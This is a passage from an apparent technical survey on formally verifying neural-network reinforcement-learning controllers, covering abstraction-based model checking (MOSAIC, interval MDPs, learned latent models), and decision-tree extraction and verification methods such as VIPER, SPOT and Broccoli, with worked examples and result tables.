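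This would be easy for a single starting state. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps give at most $2^7 = 128$ different runs, and a program could follow them all. But there are infinitely many starting states, so MOSAIC groups them into boxes and follows the boxes:

1. It splits each box into parts where the network always picks the same action. To test for an action $a$, it adds a final layer to a copy of the network, with a negative output where the network picks $a$ and a positive output elsewhere. It then bounds this output over the whole part. If the bounds lie on both sides of zero, it halves the part along its longest side and tries again.
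2. For each part and each possible fault, it computes a box that contains every possible next state.
3. It treats these boxes as new cells and repeats the process for $k$ steps, going no further from any box that touches the failure set.

The second step uses an environment abstraction $\hat E$, which must satisfy $E(s,a) \in \hat E(c,a)$ for every state $s$ in the cell $c$, where $E(s,a)$ is the real next state. This is the same condition as for the arrows in a grid, but here the successor box becomes a cell, so it doesn't extend into neighbouring grid cells. However, the number of cells can keep growing with every step.

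Bacci and Parker describe computing the successor box from the corners of the cell, which is safe only if the extreme values occur at corners. The mountain car's gravity term, $\cos(3p)$, peaks at $p = 0$, so for a cell from −0.1 to 0.1 the corners would give a box that is too small.

The result is a Markov decision process in which the choice at each cell is which part the system is in. Let $c_j$ be the parts of cell $c$, and let $f_j(w)$ be the probability that the system actually executes the sequence $w$ (one push or two, say) when the network picks its action in $c_j$. Then the model checker computes

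$$\hat p_{k+1}(c) = \max_j \sum_w f_j(w)\,\hat p_k\big(\hat E(c_j, w)\big),$$

where $\hat p_k$ is 1 for any cell that touches the failure set, and $\hat p_0$ is 0 for all others. Bacci and Parker proved that $\hat p_k(c)$ is at least as high as the true failure probability of every state in $c$. If the bound is too high for some starting box, MOSAIC splits that box and rebuilds the model from the pieces.

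In tests, MOSAIC managed seven steps on both a pendulum and a cartpole, each controlled by a network with three layers of 64 neurons. The pendulum model had up to 160,000 cells, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the cartpole model had up to 75,000. The analysis took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and about 30 for the cartpole. The bound was exactly zero for some of the pendulum's starting states and close to zero for much of the cartpole's starting region.

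In the standard cartpole, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the seven-step guarantee would cover only 0.14 seconds. Listing individual states is no better. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried this with states rounded to three decimal places, and anything beyond six steps took over five hours.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies choose at random on purpose, for example to be unpredictable to an opponent. Such a network gives each action a score $z_a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

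$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

If the environment has finitely many states, a checker can use the policy's exact action probabilities in each state, as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) does. In a continuous environment, these probabilities change from point to point, so splitting a cell into smaller ones never makes them constant within a cell.

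Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore work with ranges. For each cell $c$ and action $a$ they compute a lower bound $L(c,a)$ and an upper bound $U(c,a)$ such that

$$L(c,a) \le \pi(a \mid s) \le U(c,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ in } c.$$

Together with the environment abstraction, these bounds define an interval Markov decision process, a finite model in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The checker again assumes the worst part of each cell, and now also the worst probabilities that fit the ranges and add up to 1.

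Suppose three actions have probability ranges of 0.1–0.4, 0.3–0.6 and 0.2–0.5, and lead to cells with failure probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The checker first assigns each action its minimum, which uses 0.6. It then assigns as much of the remaining 0.4 as possible to the most dangerous action and the rest to the next. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the bound is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.24$.

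The main theorem is that this worst case is never below the true failure probability within $k$ steps, for any state in the cell. The proof is by induction on $k$. Take a real state $s$ in a cell. The checker could choose the part that contains $s$ and the network's true probabilities at $s$, because these lie within the ranges. Every real successor is then in the corresponding successor cell, whose bound is correct for $k-1$ steps by assumption. The checker's actual choice is at least as bad as this one, so its bound is at least as high. (The published proof instead uses all the upper bounds at once. In the example above they add up to 1.5, so they aren't a permitted choice, but the true probabilities repair the argument.)

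Wide ranges quickly lead to weak bounds. Suppose that somewhere in a cell the policy fails with probability between 0.05 and 0.20 per step, and that the system otherwise stays in the cell. The two-step bound is

$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^2 = 0.36.$$

After 20 steps it is 0.99. If we split the cell so that one sub-cell has the range 0.05 to 0.08, the two-step bound for a trajectory that stays in this sub-cell falls to $1 - 0.92^2 = 0.1536$. We must also show that the trajectory stays there. If it could move to the other sub-cell, where the upper limit is still 0.20, the bound would be $0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.20 = 0.264$.

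### Bounding the network over a cell

MOSAIC uses boxes, while the 2022 method also allows template polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces whose directions the designer fixes in advance. For each direction, the program stores how far the region extends. A box limits each variable separately. In two dimensions, an octagon also limits the sum and the difference of the two variables.

Octagons would remove the two impossible arrows that the box produced for the mountain car cell [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.02]. Because $p' = p + v'$, the difference $p' - v'$ equals the old position, which lies between 0 and 0.2. Unlike a box, an octagon can express this limit.

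To find the probability ranges, Bacci and Parker first bound the scores by mixed-integer linear programming. This method finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a neuron with weighted input $u$ and output $z = \max(0,u)$, they add a variable $b$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$0 \le z - u \le M b, \qquad 0 \le z \le M(1-b).$$

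If $b = 0$, the output equals the input, and if $b = 1$, the output is zero. The constant $M$ has to be larger than any value the neuron can produce, otherwise the constraints exclude real states and the bounds become unsound. The solver finds the highest score $u_a$ and the lowest score $l_a$ of every action over the cell. The probability of $a$ is then at most

$$\frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a} + \sum_{b \ne a} e^{l_b}},$$

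and the lower bound swaps the highest and lowest scores. For example, if "brake" scores between 1 and 2 and the only other action scores between 0 and 0.5, the probability of braking lies between 0.62 and 0.88. The true range may be narrower, because the extreme scores may occur at different states.

A reimplementation needs this formula rather than the printed one, which has $1 - l_b$ in place of $l_b$. For two actions that both score 0 everywhere, the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.27, although the true probability is 0.5.

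### Coarse cells and useless bounds

A sound upper bound can be too high to be useful. Bacci and Parker address this by repeatedly splitting cells until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold $\phi$ within a cell.

They reduce this computation by sampling. The program draws 1,000 random states from the cell and runs the network on each. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than $\phi$, it skips the solver and splits the cell along the direction that best separates high from low probabilities. Otherwise the solver computes rigorous bounds. Sampling therefore can't cause the model to miss a possible action, which happened in one of the mountain car models.

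The experiments covered three tasks, using small networks (two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons) on a four-core computer. A ball has to keep bouncing, a car must not hit the one in front, and a pendulum has to stay near upright. To limit the number of cells, the program can merge a new cell into an earlier one that contains it, which loses some precision.

| Task and number of steps | Cell shape | $\phi$ | Merging | Bound on failure probability | Time (min) |
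|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 | box | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, 20 | box | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, 20 | octagon | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, 7 | box | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control, 7 | box | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Cruise control, 7 | octagon | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Cruise control, 7 | octagon | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum, 6 | box | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

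The rows for the ball, which use the larger of two starting regions, support both the objection and the reply. All three bounds are for the same policy, and the last proves that the policy never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the abstraction. Someone comparing two controllers by their bounds could easily choose the worse one.

With boxes and merging, some cells became so large that they overlapped the unsafe region. Splitting by probability didn't prevent this, even with $\phi = 0.1$ in all three rows, because the threshold limits how much the network's probabilities vary within a cell, but not how much empty space a successor box encloses. A better cell shape fixed this in about the same time. But more flexible shapes don't always help. On cruise control, polyhedra with directions chosen to follow the network's decision boundaries gave a bound of 0.47 with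 merging and $\phi = 0.33$, much worse than boxes.

Refinement also takes a lot of computation. In a toy example in Bacci's thesis, the number of cells grows exponentially as the permitted variation shrinks. On the pendulum, runs with smaller thresholds or other cell shapes exceeded the three-hour limit. Most of the horizons in the table are the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within that limit.

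The cruise control bound of 0.031 is weak evidence about whether the car is safe. In one starting state, the car is 3 metres behind the other car and 4 metres per second faster. It can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, so it needs a gap of 8 metres to slow to the other car's speed, and it will crash after about 0.84 seconds whatever the policy does. The bound is below 1 only because the seven steps end before the crash.

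### Learning the finite model from recorded runs

MOSAIC and the interval method both need the equations of motion. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, learn a finite model from recorded runs instead. It consists of

- an encoder, which turns each real state into a short string of bits, called a latent state;
- a latent model, which gives the probabilities of the next latent state and predicts the reward;
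- a latent policy, which imitates the original network but sees only the latent state.

A string of 9 bits gives 512 latent states, few enough for a model checker. Each latent state represents all the real states with the same code, and training determines which states share a code. The encoder copies labels such as "unsafe" directly into reserved bits, so safe and unsafe states never share a code.

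The guarantee covers the latent policy, which has to replace the original network when the system runs. The method is therefore a form of policy extraction, and it doesn't prove anything about the original network.

Two quantities measure how well the finite model fits. The reward loss $L_R$ is the average difference between real and predicted rewards. The transition loss $L_P$ is the average distance between the distribution over the next latent state that the environment produces and the one that the latent model predicts. For discrete latent states, this distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, and it lies between 0 and 1. Both averages are over the states that the latent policy visits in the long run.

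The main theorem concerns the discounted probability of failure, in which a failure after $t$ steps counts for $\gamma^t$. On average over the visited states, the real value and the model's value differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

Roughly speaking, the model can be wrong by $L_P$ at every step, and the formula adds up these errors with their discounts.

The environment is unknown, so the transition loss has to come from samples. Delgrange and colleagues run the latent policy for $T$ steps and compute

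$$\hat L_P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[1 - \bar P(\bar s_{t+1} \mid \bar s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $\bar s_t$ is the latent state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the latent policy's action, and $\bar P$ is the latent model's transition probability. This estimates an upper bound on the loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of that bound after

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

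steps. For their settings of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.005$, this comes to about 33,400 steps. The formula derives from Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form requires independent samples. Successive steps of a run aren't independent, so a cautious user would take the samples from separate runs.

### From variational to Wasserstein models

Delgrange and colleagues first trained these models as variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data. The training loss has two terms. The distortion measures how badly the model reconstructs states, actions and rewards from the bits. The rate measures how far the next state's encoding is from the latent model's prediction.

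The encoder can make the rate almost zero by giving every state the same code, since a constant is perfectly predictable. This is called posterior collapse. On cartpole with ordinary sampling of the stored data, the encoder ended up using only two latent states. Delgrange and colleagues prevented this by rewarding even use of the codes, phasing in the rate gradually, and training more often on rare or poorly modelled steps. The latent policies then matched the original networks' rewards on five standard control tasks, but the transition loss was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6.

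Their second version, which Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, introduced, minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + L_R + \beta\,(W + L_P),$$

where $\beta$ is a weight. The new term $W$ is a Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. It compares the transitions that the original policy produces with those of the latent model under the latent policy, so reducing it brings the two policies' behaviour together. The losses from the theorem are now part of the training objective, although training measures them on the original policy's states.

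The second version also predicts the bits one after another, each depending on those before it. The first version treated them as independent, which could produce impossible states. For example, if a system moves to "goal" half the time and to "unsafe" half the time, treating the bits as independent gives a probability of one quarter to a state that is both.

Training was up to ten times faster, and posterior collapse did not occur. For each task, Delgrange and colleagues then computed a discounted probability of failure on the latent model, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Failure means reaching an unsafe state in cartpole; missing the goal in mountain car, acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and lunar lander; and ending an episode outside the safe region in pendulum. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the theorem to the measured losses.

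| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Discounted failure probability in the model | Maximum average error by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| Lunar lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so an error limit of 13 or 40 guarantees nothing. Lowering the limit to 0.05 at this discount factor would require a transition loss of about 0.0005. At cartpole's loss of 0.40, the limit falls below 1 only for discount factors under 0.71, where a failure ten steps ahead has at most about 3% of its undiscounted weight.

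The true losses may be considerably lower than the estimates. If the next latent state is a fair coin toss and the model predicts exactly that, the true loss is zero, but the estimate is 0.5. The models also predicted rewards fairly well. The predicted total reward differed from the measured one by 0.04 to 4.3, on a scale that runs from −50 to 50 if rewards are scaled as the theory assumes. This is useful evidence that the models are good, but it comes from testing.

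Discounting also makes the failure probabilities look smaller. The pendulum's property counts a failure only at the end of an episode. In the standard version, an episode lasts 200 steps, and $0.99^{200}$ is about 0.13. If all failures came at step 200, a discounted value of 0.035 would mean that about 26% of episodes fail.

Delgrange and colleagues also report that it is laborious to extract latent policies from networks that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for complex simulated robots.

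### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

A bound from an interval model holds for every starting state, provided the equations of motion are right. A learned model can be built without those equations, but its guarantee is an average over visited states, and there is a small chance that the samples were misleading.

A robot that crosses an icy patch once in 10,000 steps would cross it about three times in a sample of 33,400 steps. Even if the latent model were completely wrong about ice, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001, far less than the permitted estimation error of 0.01. An interval model whose equations include the ice covers it fully. But if the engineer forgot to include it, the proof does not cover it, while the recorded runs would still contain a few crossings.

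Delgrange and colleagues also give an error bound for individual states with the same code, but it divides by how often the policy visits them. For two states that each account for a thousandth of the time, it is 2,000 times the bound on the average error. The bound is therefore weakest for rare states, which probably include the dangerous ones in a well-trained controller.

A stated confidence of 99.5% means that the sampling procedure gives a sufficiently accurate estimate in at least 99.5% of repetitions, not that the controller is safe 99.5% of the time.

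A later method reuses small latent models for larger tasks. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains four latent policies for crossing a room, one for each exit direction, and estimates a transition loss for each. A planner then combines the policies into a controller for a grid of rooms. Rooms with a similar structure can share one latent model, so the number of models to learn doesn't grow with the number of rooms.

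Other researchers avoid averaging over visited states by estimating the ranges of an interval model from data. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) needs only noisy records of states, actions and next states, plus an upper limit on how fast nearby states can move apart (the Lipschitz constant). It uses this limit to extend observations at sampled points to the rest of a cell. The resulting bounds hold with a confidence chosen in advance, provided the limit isn't set too low. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same assumption for nonlinear systems.

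These models can still be very large. In November 2026, Nazeri and Soudjani, in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduced their size by storing the transition probabilities in factored form instead of in a single table. Their method needed up to 23 times less memory than a leading single-table method, and the probability of success it guaranteed was up to 25 percentage points higher. The test systems included a pendulum, a unicycle and a planar robot with four state variables. Both of Nazeri's methods use the finite model to construct a new policy. A designer who already has a trained network would therefore still have to bound its actions in every cell, as Bacci and Parker do.

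## Turning a trained network into a decision tree or lookup table

Bounding a network's actions in every cell takes a lot of computation, and Bacci and Parker's proofs covered at most 20 steps. In policy extraction, the designer instead verifies and deploys a simpler imitation of the network. Delgrange and colleagues' latent policies are one example, but the imitation is usually a decision tree. Each inner node compares a state variable with a threshold (such as "velocity ≤ 0.01"), and each leaf holds an action. These comparisons divide the state space into boxes with one action each, so the tree is a discrete policy whose cells vary in size. The training algorithm chooses the boxes' borders and can put them where the network changes its action.

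### How VIPER trains a tree

The simplest way to copy a network is to record some of its runs and fit a tree to them. But the tree will make small mistakes and drift into states that the network never visited, for which it has no training examples. An older algorithm, DAgger, avoids this by collecting states from the tree's own runs and labelling them with the network's actions.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to this scheme. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

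1. Run the current tree and record the states it visits. (In the first round, the network itself runs.)
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds, and draw a training sample in which states with a high weight appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one test at a time.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation. The weight of a state is

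$$w(s) = Q(s,\pi(s)) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the network's action and $Q$ is the total future reward from taking an action once and then following the network. If every action leads to about the same reward, the weight is close to zero and the tree can afford to get that state wrong. If one action makes the pole fall, the weight is large.

The weights make the trees much smaller. On a version of the Atari game Pong with seven state variables instead of images, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967.

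Bastani and colleagues also proved that weighted imitation loses little reward if the training error is small. The proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the method is a heuristic for decision trees.

For networks that output only action probabilities, not estimates of future reward, VIPER replaces $Q$ with the logarithm of each probability. The weight then measures how much more likely the network is to choose its preferred action than its least likely one. This is a good guide to danger only if the difference is largest where mistakes do the most harm. The toy Pong and cartpole trees described below came from such networks.

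### A small disagreement can affect every run

Suppose a cart rolls towards a wall at $x = 1$, moving 0.01 per step, and needs a further 0.61 to stop once it brakes. The network brakes as soon as $x$ reaches 0.37 and the tree as soon as $x$ reaches 0.40, so they agree on 97% of the interval from 0 to 1. Every run that starts to the left of 0.37 passes through the region where they disagree. In these runs, the network stops the cart before 0.99, but the tree brakes too late to stop it before 1.01, so the cart always hits the wall.

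VIPER's weights would help here. Braking prevents the crash up to 0.39, so between 0.38 and 0.39 one more step at full speed makes the crash unavoidable, and those states get a large weight. At 0.20 the network could still brake in time after a wrong action, so the mistake does almost no harm. The new tree would probably brake early enough, but that depends on accurate estimates of $Q$ and on enough samples from a very narrow interval. The tree would still need to be checked even if it agreed closely with the network, since Gross's edited policy matched 98.4% of the optimal actions and still broke its fuel requirement.

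The tree therefore needs its own proof and has to be the policy that runs.

### Proofs for Pong and cartpole

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree wins. They instead checked robustness, a step-wise property defined by how far the state can move in any variable before the action changes. For a tree, solving one small linear program per leaf gives the distance to the nearest state with a different action. This took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states on a network trained for the same game, and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

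They built a toy version of Pong for a closed-loop proof, with a wall in place of the opponent. The ball bounces without friction in a field 30 wide and 20 high, and the paddle at the bottom is 8 long. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that, like the network, played perfectly in 50 test games of 250 steps.

The proof has to cover games of any length, so it uses a property that repeats. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the field always returns there without a miss, the same argument applies from the new position, and the tree never loses. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so it has to return within $2 \times 20 / 1 = 40$ steps. The tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so 40 steps of play can be written as one formula of linear inequalities. Z3, a solver for such formulas, searched for a starting state that violates the property.

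It found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail from that start, so the extraction had introduced the error, which 50 perfect games had not revealed. Adding a test at the top of the tree, with a safer action for those states, removed the failure. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 also removed it, but this changes the game rather than the policy. With either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

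The cartpole result is much weaker. A tree with one test and two leaves earned the full reward, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the tree keeps the pole up for ten steps, which is 0.2 seconds of simulated time in the standard version. The proof uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion and does not bound the error, so strictly speaking it holds only for the approximate system.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the pole returns to upright and stays there. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, despite perfect scores, because the reward only requires the pole not to fall. They therefore extracted another tree from a classical controller that plans with a model of the system, using linear rules instead of fixed actions at the tree's leaves. They proved that this tree is stable under a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, starting from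 any state within 0.03 of upright in each variable. This is a useful result about trees, but it did not involve a network trained by reinforcement learning.

### Converting a network exactly

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) build a decision tree that gives the same action as the network in every state. Their method works for ReLU networks that pick the action with the highest output.

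The program starts with the whole state space. It looks for a neuron whose input can be both positive and negative in the current region, and splits the region where that input is zero. Once no such neuron is left, the outputs are linear in the state, and the program splits further wherever either of two outputs could be the highest. A region where only one action can have the highest output becomes a leaf. The program uses linear programming to detect empty regions, so the tree leaves out branches that no state can reach.

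A network with one hidden neuron, $z = \max(0, x_1)$, and three outputs, 0.001, 0 and $z$, becomes a decision tree with two tests and three leaves. When $x_1 \le 0$, the outputs are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the policy chooses action 1. When $x_1$ is positive, the policy chooses action 1 up to 0.001 and action 3 above that. A verifier using the tree no longer needs a variable for the neuron.

Chang and colleagues call the results soft decision trees because each node passes a weighted sum of the state variables through a smooth function. But the node then compares the output with 0.5, so each split is still a hard yes-or-no test.

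Since the tree and the network are identical policies, the controller can keep using the network while the verifier checks the tree. Using the tree made verification up to 21 times faster for mountain car over 200 steps and up to twice as fast for cartpole over 25 steps. Both comparisons use the group's own solver, so they don't show how the method compares with dedicated network verifiers. The mountain car starts between −0.11 and −0.10, well outside Gymnasium's range of starting positions.

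Converting the network helps less when the verifier has to treat the whole run as one formula. For mountain car, verification took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 64 steps with the three-leaf tree and beyond 38 steps with the network. The verifier did not get past 10 steps with any cartpole controller.

The size of the tree also limits this method. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the layers, but the exponent in the bound is the number of inputs times the number of layers. All the networks in the study were small enough to convert within a minute. Each test in the tree uses a weighted combination of all the state variables, so the tree is hardly easier to read than the network.

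### Verifying a tree in continuous time

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that small trees are not always easy to verify. Even in the simplest systems it considers, where each action moves the state in the same direction and at the same speed from every state, no program can decide for every tree whether the system reaches its goal without entering an error state. This is because a tree and such a system can together simulate any computer program, and no program can decide in general whether another halts. With a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time.

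These results don't rule out proofs for particular trees. The method of Schilling and colleagues follows a set of states through one control period at a time:

1. Send the set down the tree. If all its states pass a test, or all fail it, the whole set takes that branch. Otherwise, cut the set at the threshold and send each piece down its own branch.
2. For each piece, compute all the states the system can enter during the period under that leaf's action. The program describes them with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error.
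3. Check these states against the error states, and repeat from the states at the end of the period.

Unlike Bastani and colleagues' formula, the method catches a drone that leaves its safety corridor after one decision and returns before the next, because the second step covers the whole period between decisions.

The cuts make verification computationally demanding. If every set reached every leaf, a tree with three leaves would produce $3^{25}$ sets, or about 850 billion, after 25 periods. In practice, a set usually follows a single branch, and if it reaches several leaves with the same action, the program doesn't have to cut it.

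A proof can also extend to unlimited time if every set at the start of some period lies inside the sets from earlier periods, because the system then can't enter any new states.

| System | Tree nodes | Time (s) | What the proof shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 84 or 390 | reaches the end of its corridor |
| Cartpole | 5 | 15 or 40 | balances the pole forever |
| Acrobot | 7 | about 100 | swings up to the target height |
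| Acrobot | 9 | about 113 | swings up to the target height |
| Mountain car | 9 | 7 or 16 | reaches the top within 132 steps |

(Where there are two times, the study's results table gives the shorter one and its text the longer.)

The quadrotor has six state variables, and its tree imitates a network that Ivanov and colleagues had verified. To verify the network, they had to divide the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. Verifying the tree required no such division. This is good evidence that the tree is easier to verify, though it flies the quadrotor slightly differently from the network, so the two proofs are about different policies.

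A general tool for systems that mix continuous motion and discrete switches got stuck on the cartpole tree at the first cut, in the fifth of 25 periods. Tools for neural networks don't suit trees either, because they rely on similar states receiving similar actions, and a tree's action can jump at any threshold.

Schilling and colleagues found that the size of the tree matters less than how often the reachable states straddle a threshold. This explains why analyzing the 177-node quadrotor tree was feasible, while a preliminary attempt at a cartpole that starts with its pole hanging down failed. The starting sets are also small. For the acrobot, they had to magnify the set to show it in the plot.

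### Extracting a policy or learning it directly

Early attempts to train a simple policy directly, without first training a network, performed poorly. Bastani and colleagues tried fitted Q-iteration, an older method that trains a tree directly, on cartpole. After 200,000 runs it reached a reward of 104 out of 200, even though a tree with one test can score 200.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar failure with linear rules. They wanted a rule of the form $a = \theta_1\eta + \theta_2\omega$, where $\eta$ is a pendulum's angle and $\omega$ its angular velocity, that keeps the pendulum upright with forces between −1 and 1. Despite much tuning, neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe rule, but imitating a trained network quickly produced one.

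Their extraction searches for parameters that keep the rule's actions close to the network's along the rule's own runs, with a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. A verifier then looks for a polynomial that proves the rule safe. If the proof covers only some of the starting states, the program picks a start outside it and extracts another rule for that region. For one oscillator, the result was

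- $a = 0.39x - 1.41y$ in the region covered by the first proof,
- $a = 0.88x - 2.34y$ in the rest of the starting region.

Neither rule is provably safe from every start, but the combination is.

This worked on all 15 test systems, which have between 2 and 18 state variables. The largest took about ten minutes, and a platoon of eight cars with 16 variables took about twenty. In 1,000 simulated runs per system, the original networks failed at least once on eight of the 15. But the programs were slower to bring the system to rest. On a self-driving task they took 514 steps on average, compared with 146 for the network with the program as a safety backup.

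Zhu and colleagues report only one case in which direct training failed, and they give no figures for it. They also used a verifier to correct their extraction, which the direct methods did not have. So the comparison doesn't show that imitation itself made the difference.

Imitation can also fail when the tree is too small to represent the network's policy. Suppose a robot can cross a building by a short path with many turns or by a long straight corridor, and the network takes the path. A tree with four leaves can't represent all the turns, so the best small tree uses the corridor. But the network's labels always point towards the path, and a tree that follows them gets halfway and hits a wall. Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, call this the imitation gap.

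SPOT optimises the tree itself, for environments with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. It alternates between two tasks. First it computes the value of every state under the current tree. Then it looks for the tree $T$ that maximises

$$\sum_s \Phi(s)\, q(s, T(s)),$$

where $\Phi(s)$ counts the discounted visits to $s$ under the current tree, and $q(s,a)$ is the expected reward of taking action $a$ once and following the current tree afterwards. VIPER also favours states where a wrong action is costly, but it measures the cost on the assumption that the network takes over afterwards. In the building, that makes the path look good to a tree that can't follow it. SPOT measures the cost under the tree's own later decisions.

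An earlier method, OMDT, put the tree and the whole environment into one optimisation problem. Xiong and colleagues report that it handled up to about 10,000 states but needed hours on tic-tac-toe to beat VIPER. SPOT is about ten times faster because it fixes the state values in each round and then branches only on the choices that define the tree. SPOT solves each round's problem optimally, but the final tree isn't guaranteed to be the best overall.

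Broccoli (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025, *In Search of Trees*) needs only a deterministic simulator, not a model. It searches all trees up to a given size, with thresholds from a fixed list, for the one that reaches the goal in the fewest steps. The search is practical because it skips trees that can't behave differently from one already tried. If a tree tests $x \ge 1$ and the smallest value that passed the test during the run was 2.3, a threshold of 2 would produce the same run, so the search can go straight to 3.

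For mountain car trees of depth two, this cut the number of simulated trees from 518,000 to 20,000 and the search time from 4.7 to 0.2 seconds. With 100 starting states instead of one, the search took 0.4 seconds. The search time still grows exponentially with the size of the tree and the number of thresholds. At depth three, going from 5 to 20 thresholds per variable raised the average search time from 6 to 446 seconds.

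Broccoli's tree is guaranteed to be optimal only for the listed starting states and thresholds. The search can also establish that no tree of that size works for them. The guarantee doesn't cover starting states between the listed ones, so a safety claim about a whole region still needs a method like Schilling and colleagues', which, unlike Broccoli, requires the equations of motion.

Both SPOT and Broccoli assume a finite list of actions. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Action Environments* (Kaptein, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the effect of replacing a pendulum's real-valued torque with evenly spaced options. The training method, DTPO, improves a tree directly from its reward. Each tree had at most 16 leaves. The scores are averages over six training runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

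| Number of torques | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −684 | −500 | −775 | −780 | −1,116 | −1,052 | −1,029 |

Giving the controller more torques to choose from made it worse, probably because a tree with 16 leaves can't make use of them and because neighbouring torques are hard to tell apart in training. The lists with an odd number of torques include zero, which might explain why three torques did so well, but adding zero to the even-numbered lists didn't help overall.

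Kaptein then let each leaf output its own real-valued torque and allowed 32 leaves. The tree reached about −200, as good as a neural network trained with a standard algorithm, but it needed 12.5 million steps and the network needed 350,000. The difference in running time was smaller, and the tree was ahead for about the first 400 seconds. Another Delft thesis, van der Kuil's *Discretising Continuous Action Spaces for Optimal Decision Trees* (2025), keeps the actions discrete but chooses them in a more informed way, so that Broccoli can search for optimal trees.

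On this evidence, direct optimisation is the better choice when a very small tree is enough and either the simulator is deterministic or the environment is finite. Extraction makes more sense when a good network already exists, or when the task needs a tree too large to find by exhaustive search. For the simulated robot HalfCheetah, for example, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, against the network's 4,189.

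### A gearbox table

Car makers already run engines and gearboxes from lookup tables, and the software safety standard they follow, ISO 26262, does not cover machine learning. *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a network only to design a table for choosing gears.

They first tried to learn the table directly by Q-learning, but it converged slowly and required setting the borders by hand in advance. So they trained networks instead, sampled each one at 100 values each of vehicle speed, engine speed and pedal position, and fitted trees to the million resulting points.

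To turn a tree into a table, one collects all its thresholds and uses them as the borders of a grid. A tree of depth three had two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives $3 \times 5 \times 2 = 30$ entries. This is the half of the table for a pedal pressed no more than halfway, with identical rows merged:

| Engine speed (rpm) | Up to 20 km/h | 20 to 40 km/h | Above 40 km/h |
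|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,091 | gear 2 | gear 6 | gear 8 |
| 2,091 to 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 8 |
| Above 3,667 | gear 3 | gear 3 | gear 5 |

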